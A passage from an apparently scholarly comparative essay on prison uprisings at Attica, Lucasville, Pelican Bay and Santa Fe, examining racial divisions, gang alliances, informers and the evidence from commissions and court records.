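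The evidence on discipline is weaker because the commission's account doesn't break down punishments by race. Officers could ignore a forbidden water heater in one man's cell and punish another man for having one, so they had plenty of opportunity to discriminate. Some white prisoners said officers had threatened to withhold privileges from them if they stayed friends with Black prisoners. Until the 1960s, Attica had separate barbers and sports teams for Black and white prisoners, and in 1971 many men still chose to eat with others of their own race.

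Attica's prisoners lived under the same rules and shared many hardships, but they did not receive the same rewards. Job discrimination may also have made it easier for Black prisoners to organize, because a man's job determined which block he lived in, and he could normally use only that block's yard. Men with the same bad jobs therefore spent their free time together.

Attica differed from the California prisons that locked down whole racial groups. In the punishments the commission describes, officials confined individual prisoners to their cells or sent them to a solitary unit, so prisoners had less reason to police others of their own race.

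### Truces and petitions

The main organizations at Attica were religious or political. In March 1971 about 200 members of the Nation of Islam, a Black Muslim movement, attended a service there. The prison also had followers of the Black Panther Party, the Young Lords (a Puerto Rican radical group) and the Five Percenters, a militant offshoot of the Nation of Islam.

Skarbek's governance theory would also predict gangs at Attica. The prison was about as large as the smallest of California's men's prisons in 2015. Prisoners gambled and traded, and many carried homemade knives because they didn't trust guards to protect them from sexual assault. Skarbek could reply that New York had only six maximum security prisons, which held nine tenths of its male prisoners, so a man's reputation could follow him more easily. In any case, an organizer at Attica didn't have to make peace between racial gangs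 like California's.

He had to deal with groups that disagreed about religion and tactics. The Muslims disliked the Panthers' talk of violence. The Muslims' long campaign against pork in the prison's meals won little sympathy from Puerto Ricans, who ate it at home. The Five Percenters didn't believe that polite requests would achieve anything.

White prisoners had no organization. Lanny Boone, a prisoner who had been active in the New Left, told the New York State Special Commission on Attica that he and some young white men had only begun trying to start one. He belonged to a sociology class, taught by another prisoner, that became the main link between groups in different blocks. The class began with a textbook and 15 to 18 members, perhaps a quarter to a third of them Black. By the summer its members were coordinating efforts to lend books, teach law and interest other prisoners in politics,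 while each group stayed independent.

Earlier protests had taught prisoners that joint action could work and that officials might punish its leaders. In July 1970, some 450 men in Attica's metal shops stopped work over wages that began at 6 cents a day. The state raised the pay, then transferred several organizers. That November, prisoners at Auburn, another New York prison, seized officers in a dispute over a Black Solidarity Day. Muslim prisoners protected the hostages, who were released the same day after an official promised no reprisals. Officials still moved several suspected leaders to Attica and put them in solitary confinement. A federal judge ordered their release into the general population, where they told other prisoners about the broken promise.

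Attica's prisoners also borrowed from California. In November 1970, prisoners at Folsom had stayed in their cells for 19 days in support of a manifesto of demands. By June 1971, according to Attica's superintendent, five of his prisoners were circulating demands copied from it. He wanted to transfer all five, but New York's new corrections commissioner, Russell Oswald, refused. This model for joint protest came from a state that already had its four racial gangs and whose prisoners were fighting one another.

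On July 2 the five men sent Oswald their own manifesto. They called themselves the Attica Liberation Faction and said they spoke for prisoners of all races. They asked for better food, medical care and working conditions, and for lawyers at parole hearings, all of which prisoners of any race could want. The manifesto called prisons fascist concentration camps, but it also promised to proceed democratically and without a strike.

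The five claimed to have committees in every block. The McKay Commission concluded that their faction never had more than five members, though most prisoners shared its grievances. Other prisoners also signed petitions. Oswald replied politely and asked for time, while guards searched cells and confiscated copies of the demands.

In August the Panthers tried to form a coalition, but a Muslim leader forbade his followers to attend the Panthers' meetings. Informers told officers that other prisoners planned to kill him, so officials transferred him for his protection. In mid-August, officers saw Muslims and Panthers lined up on opposite sides of a yard while their leaders met at a table between them, with Young Lords apparently acting as go-betweens. The transfer may have removed the main obstacle to an alliance.

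On August 21, guards at California's San Quentin prison shot and killed George Jackson, a Black prisoner and radical author whom many credit with founding the Black Guerilla Family. The next morning, prisoners at Attica began a fast in protest. They walked to breakfast in silence with a Black man at the head of each row, and many wore black armbands. Some didn't know the reason at first, and not everyone skipped breakfast, but few men ate lunch or dinner. One young officer in the dining hall said he was terrified. The fast showed that Black prisoners could lead a protest that others would join, at least one that only required missing meals.

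### A fight, a broken gate and a crowd

On September 8, officers mistook two Black prisoners' playful sparring in A Yard for a fight. A lieutenant ordered one of the prisoners, Leroy Dewer, back to his cell. Dewer refused and struck the lieutenant lightly. Black and white prisoners gathered around and told the officers to leave Dewer alone. One was Ray Lamorie, a white man who ran over in his football gear. The officers backed off, which none of the commission's witnesses could remember happening before.

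That evening guards took Dewer and Lamorie to solitary confinement. Most supervisors seem to have mistaken Lamorie for Dewer's sparring partner. Prisoners expected guards to beat the two men and threw cans and jars from their cells. Lamorie lived in 5 company, a group of 40 men. Officials had sent many of the prisoners they considered troublemakers there, which made the group especially likely to resist.

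The next morning, men from 5 company were on their way back from breakfast when they attacked a lieutenant in an enclosed corridor. They then rushed the gate to Times Square, the junction between the four main blocks. A faulty weld in the gate that nobody knew about gave way, and the keys to the other corridors were on the far side.

The McKay Commission makes a strong case that nobody planned the uprising. The men who started the fighting had just left a dining hall full of other prisoners, and they began it where they expected locked gates to trap them. Before the gate's weld broke, prisoners in other corridors ignored their calls to join. The rioters burned the commissary before emptying it of food and never seriously tried to take the powerhouse. Most of the men who later led the negotiations took no part in the first violence.

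By 10:30 a.m. the rebels controlled four blocks, and 1,281 prisoners were gathering in D Yard. Many of them had not chosen to rebel. As the fighting spread, some men joined in, but most tried to reach a safe place or went along with the crowd.

### Four days in D Yard

After some quarrelling, prisoners began to organize the yard. They elected representatives, formed a security force and set up a medical station for prisoners and hostages. Leaders of the political and religious groups took prominent roles, as did others who knew the law. Most of the best-known spokesmen were Black, including L. D. Barkley, Herbert Blyden and Richard Clark. Jerry Rosenberg, a white prisoner who had taught himself law, also spoke for the yard.

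Muslim prisoners guarded the hostages throughout, as they had at Auburn. Protecting them was probably the clearest achievement of the yard's leaders, who had to restrain some very angry men. If prisoners had killed the hostages, they would have lost their leverage in negotiations.

According to the New York State Museum's *Open Wounds*, an exhibition about the uprising, the prisoners presented 28 demands similar to those in the July manifesto. They also asked for outside observers, and the state allowed 33 lawyers, politicians, journalists and others to help with the talks. Oswald accepted most of the demands but refused amnesty. On September 11, William Quinn, an officer whom prisoners had beaten in the first hours, died of his injuries, which meant that prisoners could now face murder charges.

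After Auburn, men at Attica had good reason to doubt a promise of no reprisals that wasn't legally binding. Better food would help everyone in the yard, but amnesty from prosecution mattered most to those who had fought or led. Months later, interviewers for the New York State Special Commission on Attica asked men from D Yard whether they had favored holding out for criminal amnesty. About 34 percent of those who answered said yes. Roughly one in six of them weren't afraid for themselves but wanted to protect the elected representatives.

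That is evidence of loyalty, but only from a minority. The other 66 percent said they had opposed holding out, often because they thought amnesty was impossible. By then they knew how the standoff had ended, which may have changed how they remembered their views.

On September 13, police and guards attacked. They fired for about six minutes, and the museum says they shot more than 2,000 projectiles into the yard. Officials spread false stories that prisoners had cut the hostages' throats, but it soon emerged that gunfire had killed the hostages.

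The assault killed 39 people. The museum counts nine hostages among them, while Time's *A Year Ago at Attica* gives ten hostages and 29 prisoners. The higher figure fits the memorial at Attica, which honors 11 employees, including Quinn. Quinn and three prisoners killed by other prisoners bring the death toll to 43.

### How many white prisoners joined willingly

In April 1972 Steven Rosenfeld, a lawyer for the New York State Special Commission on Attica, presented figures on who had been in D Yard and how they said they had got there.

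| | Black | White | Puerto Rican |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prisoners at Attica | 54.2% | 36.1% | 8.7% |
| Prisoners in D Yard | 63.8% | 26.3% | 9.5% |
| Those who said they went willingly | 81% | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| Those who said others coerced them | 41% | 46.5% | 12% |

About two in five of Attica's white prisoners (340 of roughly 810) were in the yard, compared with two in three Black prisoners. Some of this gap is probably due to where men were that morning, since white prisoners held most of the jobs in places such as the powerhouse, which the rebels never took.

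Of the men interviewed, 9.5 percent said they had gone to the yard willingly. Another 39.5 percent said they were confused or followed the crowd, 38.2 percent said other prisoners had forced them, and 12.8 percent were already there. If the men interviewed had the same racial mix as the yard, about one in eight Black prisoners and one in 18 white prisoners said they had gone willingly. Two thirds of the white men said others had forced them, compared with a quarter of the Black men.

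These percentages would mean that only about 19 white prisoners said they went willingly, even if the commission had interviewed everyone in D Yard. The true number was almost certainly higher, because admitting it might have helped a prosecutor. The commission's chief lawyer, Arthur Liman, warned that prisoners would hesitate to do so, and most of the suspected leaders gave no answer.

But fear of prosecution doesn't easily explain the racial gap, because Black prisoners had at least as much reason to claim coercion and far fewer did. White men may have expected investigators to believe them more readily, which could account for part of the difference. The figures also cover only how men entered the yard. Over the next four days, some who arrived unwillingly may have come to support the demands, and some volunteers may have changed their minds.

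Age made less difference than race to whether prisoners said they had joined willingly. By the same calculation, about 11 percent of men under 30 said they had, compared with 8 percent of older men, although the McKay Commission blamed the uprising partly on a new generation of politically aware prisoners.

One white prisoner, writing in the magazine *National Review*, estimated that the rebels made up no more than a tenth of the prison population and called them political fanatics. He may have been about right on the number of committed participants, but the other men weren't necessarily content with conditions at Attica. A prisoner could want more showers and still be unwilling to face state police armed with rifles.

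### The three prisoners killed by other prisoners

During the occupation, prisoners killed three white prisoners, Barry Schwartz, Kenneth Hess and Michael Privitera. Other prisoners had accused Schwartz and Hess of betraying the uprising.

If the killers had chosen their victims without regard to race or anything associated with it, the chance that all three would be white would have been about 2 percent. That calculation can't show a racial motive, because white men were less likely to support the occupation and so may have been more likely to be suspected of disloyalty. The convict code condemned informers of any race.

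The killings show that the yard's unity rested partly on fear. Its leaders protected the hostages, whom many prisoners hated, but three prisoners were killed while those leaders were supposed to be keeping order. Any white prisoner already nervous about being in the yard would have had reason to keep quiet. Still, the violence among prisoners was far less than in the 1980 riot at Santa Fe, New Mexico, where prisoners killed 33 others. The record also does not describe Black and white prisoners at Attica fighting as opposing sides.

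### Reform or Black revolution

The McKay Commission rejected the idea that revolutionaries had plotted the uprising. It compared Attica to the 1960s riots in American cities, in which anger built up after peaceful efforts failed and a small incident set off the violence. Herman Badillo, a congressman who served as an observer, thought the 28 demands showed men trying to get decent living conditions. The historian Heather Ann Thompson, in *Blood in the Water* (2016), also treats the uprising as a struggle for basic rights, and writes at length about the state's violence and its efforts to avoid responsibility.

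In *Tip of the Spear* (2023), the anthropologist Orisanmi Burton places Attica within a longer revolt that included the New York City jail rebellions of 1970 and the Auburn prison rebellion. In his account, Black revolutionaries led this movement, and many of them wanted to abolish prisons. He disagrees with views that reduce Attica to a campaign for better prisons.

The evidence for Black leadership is strong. Panthers pursued the coalition, Muslims guarded the hostages, Black men headed the rows during the fast, and four fifths of the admitted volunteers were Black. Burton's account could also be right even if nobody planned the fight in the corridor, because an existing movement can take advantage of an accident. The commission had little basis for judging what the most radical men wanted, since most suspected leaders wouldn't speak to it.

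It is harder to show that the prisoners in the yard as a whole wanted a revolution. The July manifesto contained no demand that the state free the prisoners who wrote it, and the September demands were mostly for reforms that a prison could make. Radicals may have asked for reforms because other prisoners would support them, while hoping for much more. A Black revolutionary movement could therefore have led a multiracial crowd whose members mostly wanted better conditions or to get out alive.

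### Causes and background conditions

The broken gate is the most plausible cause of the uprising's size. The McKay Commission estimated that fewer than 300 prisoners and ten officers were in A Block and its yard at the time. If the weld had held, the authorities would probably have faced a serious disturbance there but no occupation of D Yard. The removal of Dewer and Lamorie explains why 5 company was so angry that morning. The groups that had been meeting all summer, rather than either event, explain how a crowd of strangers could organize itself within hours, because their leaders and the discipline of the Muslim prisoners reappeared in the yard.

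Ignored petitions probably contributed too. When Oswald asked for more time in a recorded message on September 2, one prisoner heard others throw their earphones against the wall. The similarity between the July and September demands also suggests that the grievances were real rather than invented afterwards as an excuse. But grievances alone can't explain why the uprising happened at Attica. The commission thought conditions there were about the same as in New York's other maximum security prisons, and that Attica was probably the first to erupt by chance.

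Bad food, an almost entirely white staff and a young urban population were common in New York's prisons, so it is difficult to treat any of them as the decisive cause of the uprising. These conditions could have made revolt more likely at every prison without determining which one revolted. Job discrimination probably helps explain Black prisoners' anger, and it may explain why fewer white prisoners joined, because they had better jobs to lose. The commission never tested that link.

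Attica also had no racial gangs like California's, which may have mattered. No gang leader stood to lose drug income in a lockdown, and no white gang ordered its members to stay out of the uprising. But white prisoners had no leader who could bring them in as a group, as leaders of racial gangs later did at Lucasville and Pelican Bay. Each had to decide for himself whether to join, often with an angry crowd coming down the corridor.

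## Lucasville and Pelican Bay, where racial gangs acted together

White prisoners at Attica had no organization that could commit them to the revolt as a group. White prisoners at Lucasville, Ohio, had one in 1993, the Aryan Brotherhood, which helped run an eleven-day uprising alongside a group of mostly Black Muslims and a Black gang. In 2011, alleged leaders of California's four oldest racial gangs together called a hunger strike at Pelican Bay. In both cases the gangs remained separate and formed alliances in which each leader still spoke for his own men.

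### The tuberculosis test

The Southern Ohio Correctional Facility, a maximum security prison near Lucasville, held 1,804 men in April 1993, about 200 more than its limit. *Layers of Injustice*, by the historian and lawyer Staughton Lynd, draws on official inquiries to describe the prison. The prisoners were 57 percent Black and most of the guards were white. Prisoners could make one five-minute phone call a year. Under the warden, Arthur Tate, they also had to walk the corridors in double file, sometimes next to men they hated.

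Tate's staff had also been mixing cells by race. A prisoner quoted in *Black and White and Dead All Over* (Lynd, 1998) said the share of cells that were racially mixed had risen from 1.7 percent to between 26 and 31 percent.

That spring the state ordered tuberculosis tests for every prisoner. The test was an injection containing phenol, which many Muslim prisoners regarded as a form of alcohol and therefore forbidden. On April 5 their imam, Siddique Abdullah Hasan (Carlos Sanders in the court records), met Tate and asked for a different test. Tate refused. The Muslims then learned that he planned to lock down the prison on April 12 and test everyone, by force if necessary. According to Lynd, three members of Tate's staff warned him against the plan.

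Reginald Williams, a Muslim who later testified for the state, said the plan was to barricade a single cellblock until someone came from the corrections department's headquarters in Columbus. In a similar action in 1985, prisoners in another block held two guards for 15 hours and released them unharmed, and conditions there improved.

The takeover began on the afternoon of Easter Sunday, April 11, when the prison was short-staffed. Williams testified that he put a knife to an officer's neck and asked for his keys, but the officer grabbed the blade and other prisoners jumped on him. Within an hour the rioters held all eight cellblocks of the section called L Block and had taken a dozen officers hostage.

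### Three gangs and a "convict race"

Accounts agree that the Muslims started the uprising but differ on how far the gangs had planned it together. The Ohio Supreme Court's *State v. Robb* (2000) describes meetings before April 11 at which Muslim leaders tried to settle conflicts with the Aryan Brotherhood and the Black Gangster Disciples and form a united front against the authorities. The court's *State v. Skatzes* (2004) adds that senior Aryans and Muslims met in the gym the night before. But George Skatzes, an Aryan leader, told Lynd that he had no warning. Much of the courts' evidence came from prisoners who had made deals with prosecutors, so the extent of the planning is uncertain.

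The gangs wanted different things. The Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Skatzes* (2003) notes that it was unusual for them to work together, and that the Muslims objected to the tuberculosis test while the Aryans objected to racially mixed cells. The Disciples had no strong ideology and made money from protection and contraband. Black and white prisoners made joint demands about the test, separate cells for each race, overcrowding, medical care, food and phone calls. The Muslims could therefore support the Aryans' demand for separate cells in return for their support over the test.

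According to the Ohio Supreme Court, L Block held 40 or 50 Muslims, 20 to 30 Aryans and 10 to 12 Disciples at the start of the siege. Together they equaled roughly a fifth of the 407 men who eventually surrendered, though each gang recruited more members during the siege. While the gangs temporarily ran L Block in place of the guards, the Muslims held block L-6, the Aryans L-2 and the Disciples L-1. Most other prisoners stayed in the gym and the central corridor. Only Muslims, their sympathizers and two leaders of the other gangs could enter L-6. Each gang held some of the hostages.

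A police sergeant who photographed the walls afterwards testified that "Black and white together" appeared again and again. He also found the slogans "Convict unity" and "Convict race". In the same blocks were swastikas, "Supreme White Power", a Muslim crescent and a six-pointed star that he associated with the Disciples. The prisoners divided themselves by race, but the phrase "Convict race" described everyone the state had locked up as a single race. The other symbols show that the gangs still kept their own identities.

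Some of this unity took work. On the first day, white prisoners gathered in the gym, which made Black prisoners nervous. Skatzes told Lynd that a Black prisoner asked him to calm things down. He said he put his arm around a Black man he had never met and told the white prisoners that if guards came in, "they're going to shoot us all, no matter what color we are."

The gangs also relied on force, posting men at the exits to stop others leaving. Their leaders ordered public beatings of a man accused of rape and another who had tried to escape. About half of L Block's residents had got out to the yard early on. As in D Yard at Attica, the number of men inside doesn't show how many supported the uprising.

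### Who died, and why

Prisoners killed nine other prisoners and one officer, Robert Vallandingham. At least seven of the nine were white. Special prosecutor Daniel Hogan told a jury that all six prisoners killed on the first day were white. David Sommers, whom prisoners killed during the surrender, was also white.

White men made up 43 percent of L Block, so the chance that six men picked from the block without regard to race would all be white was about 1 in 150. This is a stronger sign of racial selection than the three deaths at Attica. But the killers chose mainly from men they believed to be informers, and white prisoners, who were outnumbered, may have been more likely to turn to the staff for protection. Phelps, in *Black and White on the Inside*, a review of Lynd's 2004 book on the uprising, reports that all but one of the dead prisoners were confirmed informers.

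The Ohio Supreme Court's *State v. LaMar* (2002) gives the state's account of the first killings. Keith LaMar, a Black prisoner who belonged to none of the gangs, went into L Block to check on his belongings and found that the Muslims had closed the exits. He offered to kill the informers locked in L-6 if the Muslims then let his group leave, and a Muslim leader returned with permission. Masked men went from cell to cell with bats and shovels. They spared one suspected informer on condition that he kill another.

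LaMar denied all of this, and four prisoners testified that they had seen him in the yard early in the riot. Lynd finds the supposed motive implausible because someone trying to avoid trouble would be unlikely to commit murder. He thinks Stacey Gordon, a Muslim in charge of security who became a prosecution witness, probably led the squad. He also cites testimony that Hasan had ordered the suspects locked up for their own safety. In either version, prisoners who proclaimed unity allowed others to kill men who couldn't defend themselves.

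Later victims died for various reasons. In K Block, outside the occupied area, men in a crowded cell strangled Dennis Weaver after someone accused him of informing. Muslims killed Bruce Harris on the last day for disrupting their prayers. Sommers had run the telephones and overheard the leaders' meetings, and the Ohio Supreme Court says the Aryans killed him because he knew too much. White men also took part in killing Earl Elder, another suspected informer. These killings don't look like a race war, though the first day's deaths must have frightened white prisoners whatever the motive. Hogan spoke of a "paranoia" that lasted for days.

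### Who ordered the officer's death

On April 12 the authorities cut off water and electricity to L Block. Prisoners wrote their demands and a threat to kill a guard on bedsheets and hung them from the windows. On April 14 a state spokeswoman told reporters that this was "a standard threat", and prisoners heard her on battery-powered radios. The next morning Skatzes told negotiators by phone that a guard would die if the power and water weren't back by 10:30. Shortly after 11, four masked men carried Vallandingham's body into the yard.

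According to the state's account in the Ohio Supreme Court's *State v. Sanders* (2001), gang leaders had agreed to kill a guard if the authorities ignored their ultimatum, and each gang was to supply a man. Hasan then told James Were, another Muslim, to "take care of his business" if he heard nothing within half an hour. On Were's orders, two prisoners strangled the officer.

Lynd argues that Anthony Lavelle, who led the Disciples, arranged the killing without the other leaders' consent. Three former members of his gang said under oath that he had tried to recruit them to kill a guard. Others testified that they saw him enter L-6 with two masked men. Several witnesses said that Were knocked Lavelle to the ground after learning that the Muslim leaders hadn't approved the killing. Lavelle told an investigator that he had been in L-6 and described the officer's struggle, but he later said he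 had made this up to please the investigator.

A secret FBI recording of that morning's meeting supports Lynd on one point. The leaders discussed killing a guard, but Lavelle, the state's main witness, testified that they planned to meet again before making a final decision. The evidence for Hasan's order came from Kenneth Law, who withdrew his testimony in 2000 and again in 2003. Even the Ohio Supreme Court reports that men from different gangs had gathered to kill a guard but that someone killed Vallandingham before they acted.

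Lynd campaigned for the condemned men, and many of his witnesses were prisoners with loyalties of their own. Phelps calls Lynd's theory as conjectural as the state's but just as plausible. The theory makes the convictions of Hasan and Were for ordering the murder look unsafe, but the leaders still bear some responsibility because they had authorized a threat to kill a guard by a deadline, and a guard died soon after it passed.

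If the state is right, the alliance was strong enough to make even the decision to kill jointly, but if Lynd is right, a gang with a dozen members could involve everyone else in a murder they hadn't agreed to. Lavelle remained one of the three chief negotiators in either case. The other leaders still had to bargain for their lives, and they could hardly exclude him without losing the Disciples.

### A joint settlement and separate deals

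The final talks took place across a prison fence. Hasan spoke for the Muslims, Lavelle for the Disciples and Jason Robb for the Aryans, and Niki Schwartz, a Cleveland lawyer, advised them. On April 21 they accepted 21 points that Tate had signed, and the prisoners came out over several hours. The authorities did not storm the prison, so Lucasville avoided most of the bloodshed that ended the Attica uprising.

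WYSU's *It's been 30 years since the Lucasville prison riot* (2023) describes officials as agreeing to 21 demands, which overstates what the prisoners won. The state promised to "evaluate and improve" work and programs, review mail and visiting rules, and make "attempts" to speed up a new phone system. Its firmest promises were impartial prosecutions and no retaliation.

Those promises mattered most to the leaders, and Lynd says the state broke its word. Two injured prisoners swore that investigators, before knowing who had killed anyone, told them they wanted to convict the leaders. No physical evidence tied any suspect to a victim, so prosecutors needed prisoners to testify. The head of Ohio's prisons later wrote that the key to convictions was "eroding the loyalty and fear inmates felt toward their gangs".

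*Let Lucasville Uprising Prisoners Tell Their Own Stories!* (Lynd and Lynd) describes how this worked on Lavelle. Officials held him, Hasan and Skatzes in adjacent cells. They took Skatzes away to ask him to cooperate, and when he refused, they kept him elsewhere for several days. He protested that the others would think he was an informer. Lavelle did think so. He wrote to Robb that Skatzes had "chosen to be a cop", and soon made his own deal. Prosecutors told a judge that they had given Lavelle a choice between testifying and facing a death sentence.

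Juries sentenced five men to death: Hasan, Were and LaMar, who are Black, and Robb and Skatzes, who are white. The five later went on hunger strike together over their treatment on death row, so the alliance outlasted the uprising for those who hadn't made deals. Lynd suspects that prosecutors targeted Robb and Skatzes because they had allied with Black prisoners. The simpler explanation is that both were prominent leaders, and prosecutors pursued leaders of every race.

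LaMar's execution was set for January 13, 2027. Donaldson (2026), in *More Ohio death row inmates see delayed execution dates under DeWine*, reports that the state has postponed executions scheduled from January 13 to March 18 of that year.

### Informing as the way out of the SHU

Pelican Bay State Prison, near California's border with Oregon, opened in 1989 with a security housing unit, or SHU, designed for long-term solitary confinement. The SHU held about 1,100 men in 2011. They spent more than 22 hours a day in windowless cells and exercised alone in a small concrete yard. More than 500 had been there for over ten years, and 78 for over twenty.

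Many were held in the SHU for alleged gang ties rather than a specific act of violence. Officials could send a man there indefinitely by "validating" him as a member or associate of a prison gang, which took three pieces of evidence, such as a tattoo, a drawing or a confidential informer's statement. They reviewed each case every six years to see whether the man was still active in the gang, and a few more pieces of such evidence could keep him there for another six.

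The surest way out was "debriefing", in which a prisoner told officials everything he knew about the gang and its members. Prisoners summed up their choices as "parole, snitch or die". A man who debriefed broke the oldest rule of the convict code, put himself and perhaps his family in danger, and usually had to spend the rest of his sentence in protective housing. A prisoner validated by mistake might have nothing to tell officials.

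Officials designed this policy to break up gangs one man at a time. It must have removed some members, but it left behind the men who had refused for years to inform. Permeability is the degree to which a person believes he can leave a low-status group by his own efforts, and for these men the SHU's permeability was very low. The rule applied equally to every race, so men from rival gangs had the same reason to want it abolished.

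Around 2006, officials moved men they considered gang leaders into a section known as the short corridor to cut them off from their followers. This put rivals within earshot of each other. Four of these men became the prisoners' main representatives. Officials linked Todd Ashker to the Aryan Brotherhood, Arturo Castellanos to the Mexican Mafia, Sitawa Nantambu Jamaa to the Black Guerilla Family and Antonio Guillen to Nuestra Familia. Ashker denied belonging to a gang.

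They couldn't meet freely, but they could talk through perforated cell doors and shout along the corridor. They discussed law and politics, and read about the Irish prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981. Families, lawyers and sympathetic newspapers carried their plans to other prisons. Officials believed gang networks also carried the plans, which is likely because those networks already existed.

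### Strikes and a truce

The first hunger strike began on July 1, 2011. The strikers' five main demands were an end to group punishment, an end to debriefing, limits on long-term solitary confinement, better food, and more programs and privileges. About 6,600 prisoners across the state took part at the strike's peak that July. Officials offered small concessions, including warm caps and wall calendars, and promised to review the gang policy. The strike ended after three weeks, but a second began in September when prisoners thought the review was making no progress.

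In August 2012 the four representatives and twelve other men issued the Agreement to End Hostilities. It called for all hostilities between racial groups in California's prisons and county jails to stop on October 10. Men with personal disputes were to try every diplomatic means of settling them and, above all, to keep them from becoming conflicts between racial groups.

Under the agreement, prisoners could stay in their groups, but the groups had to keep one man's quarrel from becoming everyone's. According to governance theory, they already did this. The agreement was new in that leaders made the promise publicly, for the whole state at once, and tied it to a campaign against the prison department.

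The third strike began on July 8, 2013, when about 30,000 prisoners, more than a fifth of the state's total, refused meals. About 12,400 were still refusing after three days, and only about 100 were when the strike ended on September 5. A few dozen of those 100 had gone without food for all 60 days. State legislators had by then promised hearings on solitary confinement.

Ashker and another prisoner had also sued in 2009 without a lawyer, and in 2012 the Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, helped turn their case into a class action. The center argued that a decade or more of isolation was cruel and unusual punishment, and that the gang reviews denied prisoners due process. The state settled in September 2015. It agreed to stop sending men to the SHU for gang membership alone. They would go there only for a serious offense and for a fixed term, followed by a program leading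 back to the general population. Over the following years the state moved more than a thousand men out of isolation.

The settlement gave other men the release from the SHU that the state had long reserved for informers. The strikes probably helped by drawing attention to the SHU, but the lawsuit was already under way, and in 2012 the state had begun a pilot program that let some men earn their way out without debriefing. It is hard to say how much the state would have conceded without the protests.

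### A human-rights movement or a gang maneuver

The organizers described their campaign as a human-rights movement, but Jeffrey Beard, who ran California's prisons, called it a gang power play. In August 2013 he wrote in the Los Angeles Times that violent gangs were putting extreme pressure on prisoners to take part, and that their leaders wanted to regain the power to terrorize other people.

The fall in numbers is some evidence against Beard's first claim. If gangs forced 30,000 men to strike, they apparently didn't force most of them to continue for even three days. Pressure could still have led men to refuse a few meals, particularly on yards where almost everybody did. Most strikers weren't in Pelican Bay's SHU, so whether they acted out of sympathy, deference or fear, they were supporting a demand that would mainly benefit others.

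Beard's claim about motives has better support. In 2024, a federal jury convicted two of the agreement's sixteen signatories, Ronald Yandell and Danny Troxell, of racketeering conspiracy in a trial over Aryan Brotherhood crimes that included murder and drug trafficking. The convictions don't show that the other fourteen were involved in organized crime, or that the complaints about the SHU were false, since a gang leader who runs a drug business can still suffer from twenty years in a windowless cell.

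The two readings are difficult to separate because a leader who wanted humane treatment and one who wanted to resume gang business would both have asked to leave the SHU. The same protest could serve both aims.

It is uncertain whether the truce reduced violence. Skarbek's impression was that gang warfare in California's prisons had declined in roughly the same years, but he linked the decline to the fall in the prison population. The state was also ending lockdowns by race and moving men out of the SHU, so it is hard to isolate the truce's effect in any statewide count of fights.

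The agreement didn't end interracial violence. In August 2015, three years to the day after the date on the agreement, prisoners at a high-security prison near Sacramento killed Hugo Pinell, an associate of George Jackson who had spent decades in isolation. A brawl involving about 70 prisoners followed, and officials accused two white men of the killing. The killing doesn't show that the agreement had no effect, because a truce can fail in one yard and still prevent fights in others.

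Court supervision of the settlement is over. A judge had extended it after finding that the state was still violating prisoners' rights, partly by misusing statements from confidential informers. A federal appeals court overturned the extensions in 2023. In March 2025, the state restricted movement in its high-security units after a surge of attacks.

### What held the alliances together

| | Lucasville, 1993 | Pelican Bay, 2011 to 2013 |
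|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Heads of three gangs, each with its own territory and hostages | Four alleged gang leaders in one corridor |
| Shared demand | A list that combined different gangs' grievances | An end to indefinite isolation |
| Individual exit | Leaving for the yard on the first day, or testifying afterwards | Debriefing, or a rarely successful review |
| What leaders stood to lose | Trade, their lives in an assault, and later their freedom | Their health, and few remaining privileges |

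Pelican Bay fits the prediction that gang leaders become more willing to protest once officials have cut them off from trade. Lucasville fits it less well. The Disciples joined even though they had a contraband business to protect. They may have had little choice, since they had a dozen men in a block that the Muslims had already seized. The Muslims had started the uprising over a religious duty, a motive that a prediction based on lost income leaves out.

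The type of demand also affected how long the gangs needed one another. At Lucasville, the Aryans could have accepted separate cells and abandoned the Muslims, or the Muslims could have accepted a different tuberculosis test. Holding hostages and facing a possible assault gave both groups a reason to stay together until the surrender. In the SHU, one policy change would help men from all four gangs, so officials had no obvious way to satisfy only one gang.

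Officials could still make offers to individuals. Lavelle accepted one within about a year of the surrender, when he faced a possible death sentence and believed an ally had already betrayed him. The men who led the strikes at Pelican Bay had been refusing a similar offer for years, and each knew that his neighbors had done the same.

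## Comparative studies of prison riots

Attica, Lucasville and Pelican Bay are poor evidence of how often prisoners unite, because they are famous partly for that unity. In February 1980, prisoners who took over the Penitentiary of New Mexico, near Santa Fe, instead killed 33 other prisoners in a day and a half. Sociologists have compared this riot with others to find out why order in a prison collapses, but their findings are less useful for explaining why prisoners sometimes unite afterward.

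### Thirty-six hours at Santa Fe

The fullest account is the New Mexico Attorney General's *Report of the Attorney General on the February 2 and 3, 1980 Riot* (1980). Investigators promised witnesses anonymity and left out anything that might affect a criminal trial, so the report describes the victims in some detail but includes little about who killed them.

The prison held 1,157 men that weekend, about 180 more than it had room for. Only 25 employees were on duty, including those in the towers and on patrol outside. Cellblock 5, a maximum security unit, was under renovation, and officials had moved most of its residents to an open dormitory called E-2. Some of the men there had smuggled in yeast and raisins to make alcohol. By 10:30 on Friday night they were drunk, angry and talking about taking over the prison. They agreed that two of them would lie in the beds nearest the door and rush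 it when officers came to close the day room.

At about 1:40 a.m. prisoners overpowered four officers, and soon afterwards they caught four more outside another dormitory. A corridor gate that officers were supposed to lock at night was open, so the prisoners could reach the control center, which held the keys to the whole prison. They used a fire extinguisher to break its bullet-resistant glass, which workers had installed a few weeks earlier, and controlled the prison within 22 minutes of the first attack.

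The rioters released the men in the maximum security cellblock, looted the pharmacy, sniffed glue and paint thinner, and found acetylene torches. Around 7 a.m. they cut their way into Cellblock 4, where 96 men lived in protective custody. For hours these men had watched through the windows as prisoners across the yard left their cells, and they had flashed SOS signals at the police along the fence. Officials had a key to the block's back door but none to the gate behind it. The rioters shouted "Kill the snitches" and called out the names of the men they wanted. They tortured some of their victims before killing them. Other men in the block survived by masking their faces and denying who they were.

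Twelve of Cellblock 4's 96 residents died, or one in eight, compared with about one in 50 in the rest of the prison. Most prisoners assumed anyone in Cellblock 4 was an informer, although some residents were there for other reasons. But the other 21 victims lived elsewhere, and the report gives no motive for most of those killings, so hatred of informers may explain only part of the violence.

Most prisoners tried to get out. On Saturday morning, 84 men who had barricaded themselves against the rioters in another dormitory broke out through a window. More than 350 prisoners had fled by that evening, and about 800 by eight the next morning. Only about 100 were still inside when police retook the prison without a fight on Sunday afternoon. The prison psychologist suspected that a group of 15 to 20 men was responsible for the systematic killing.

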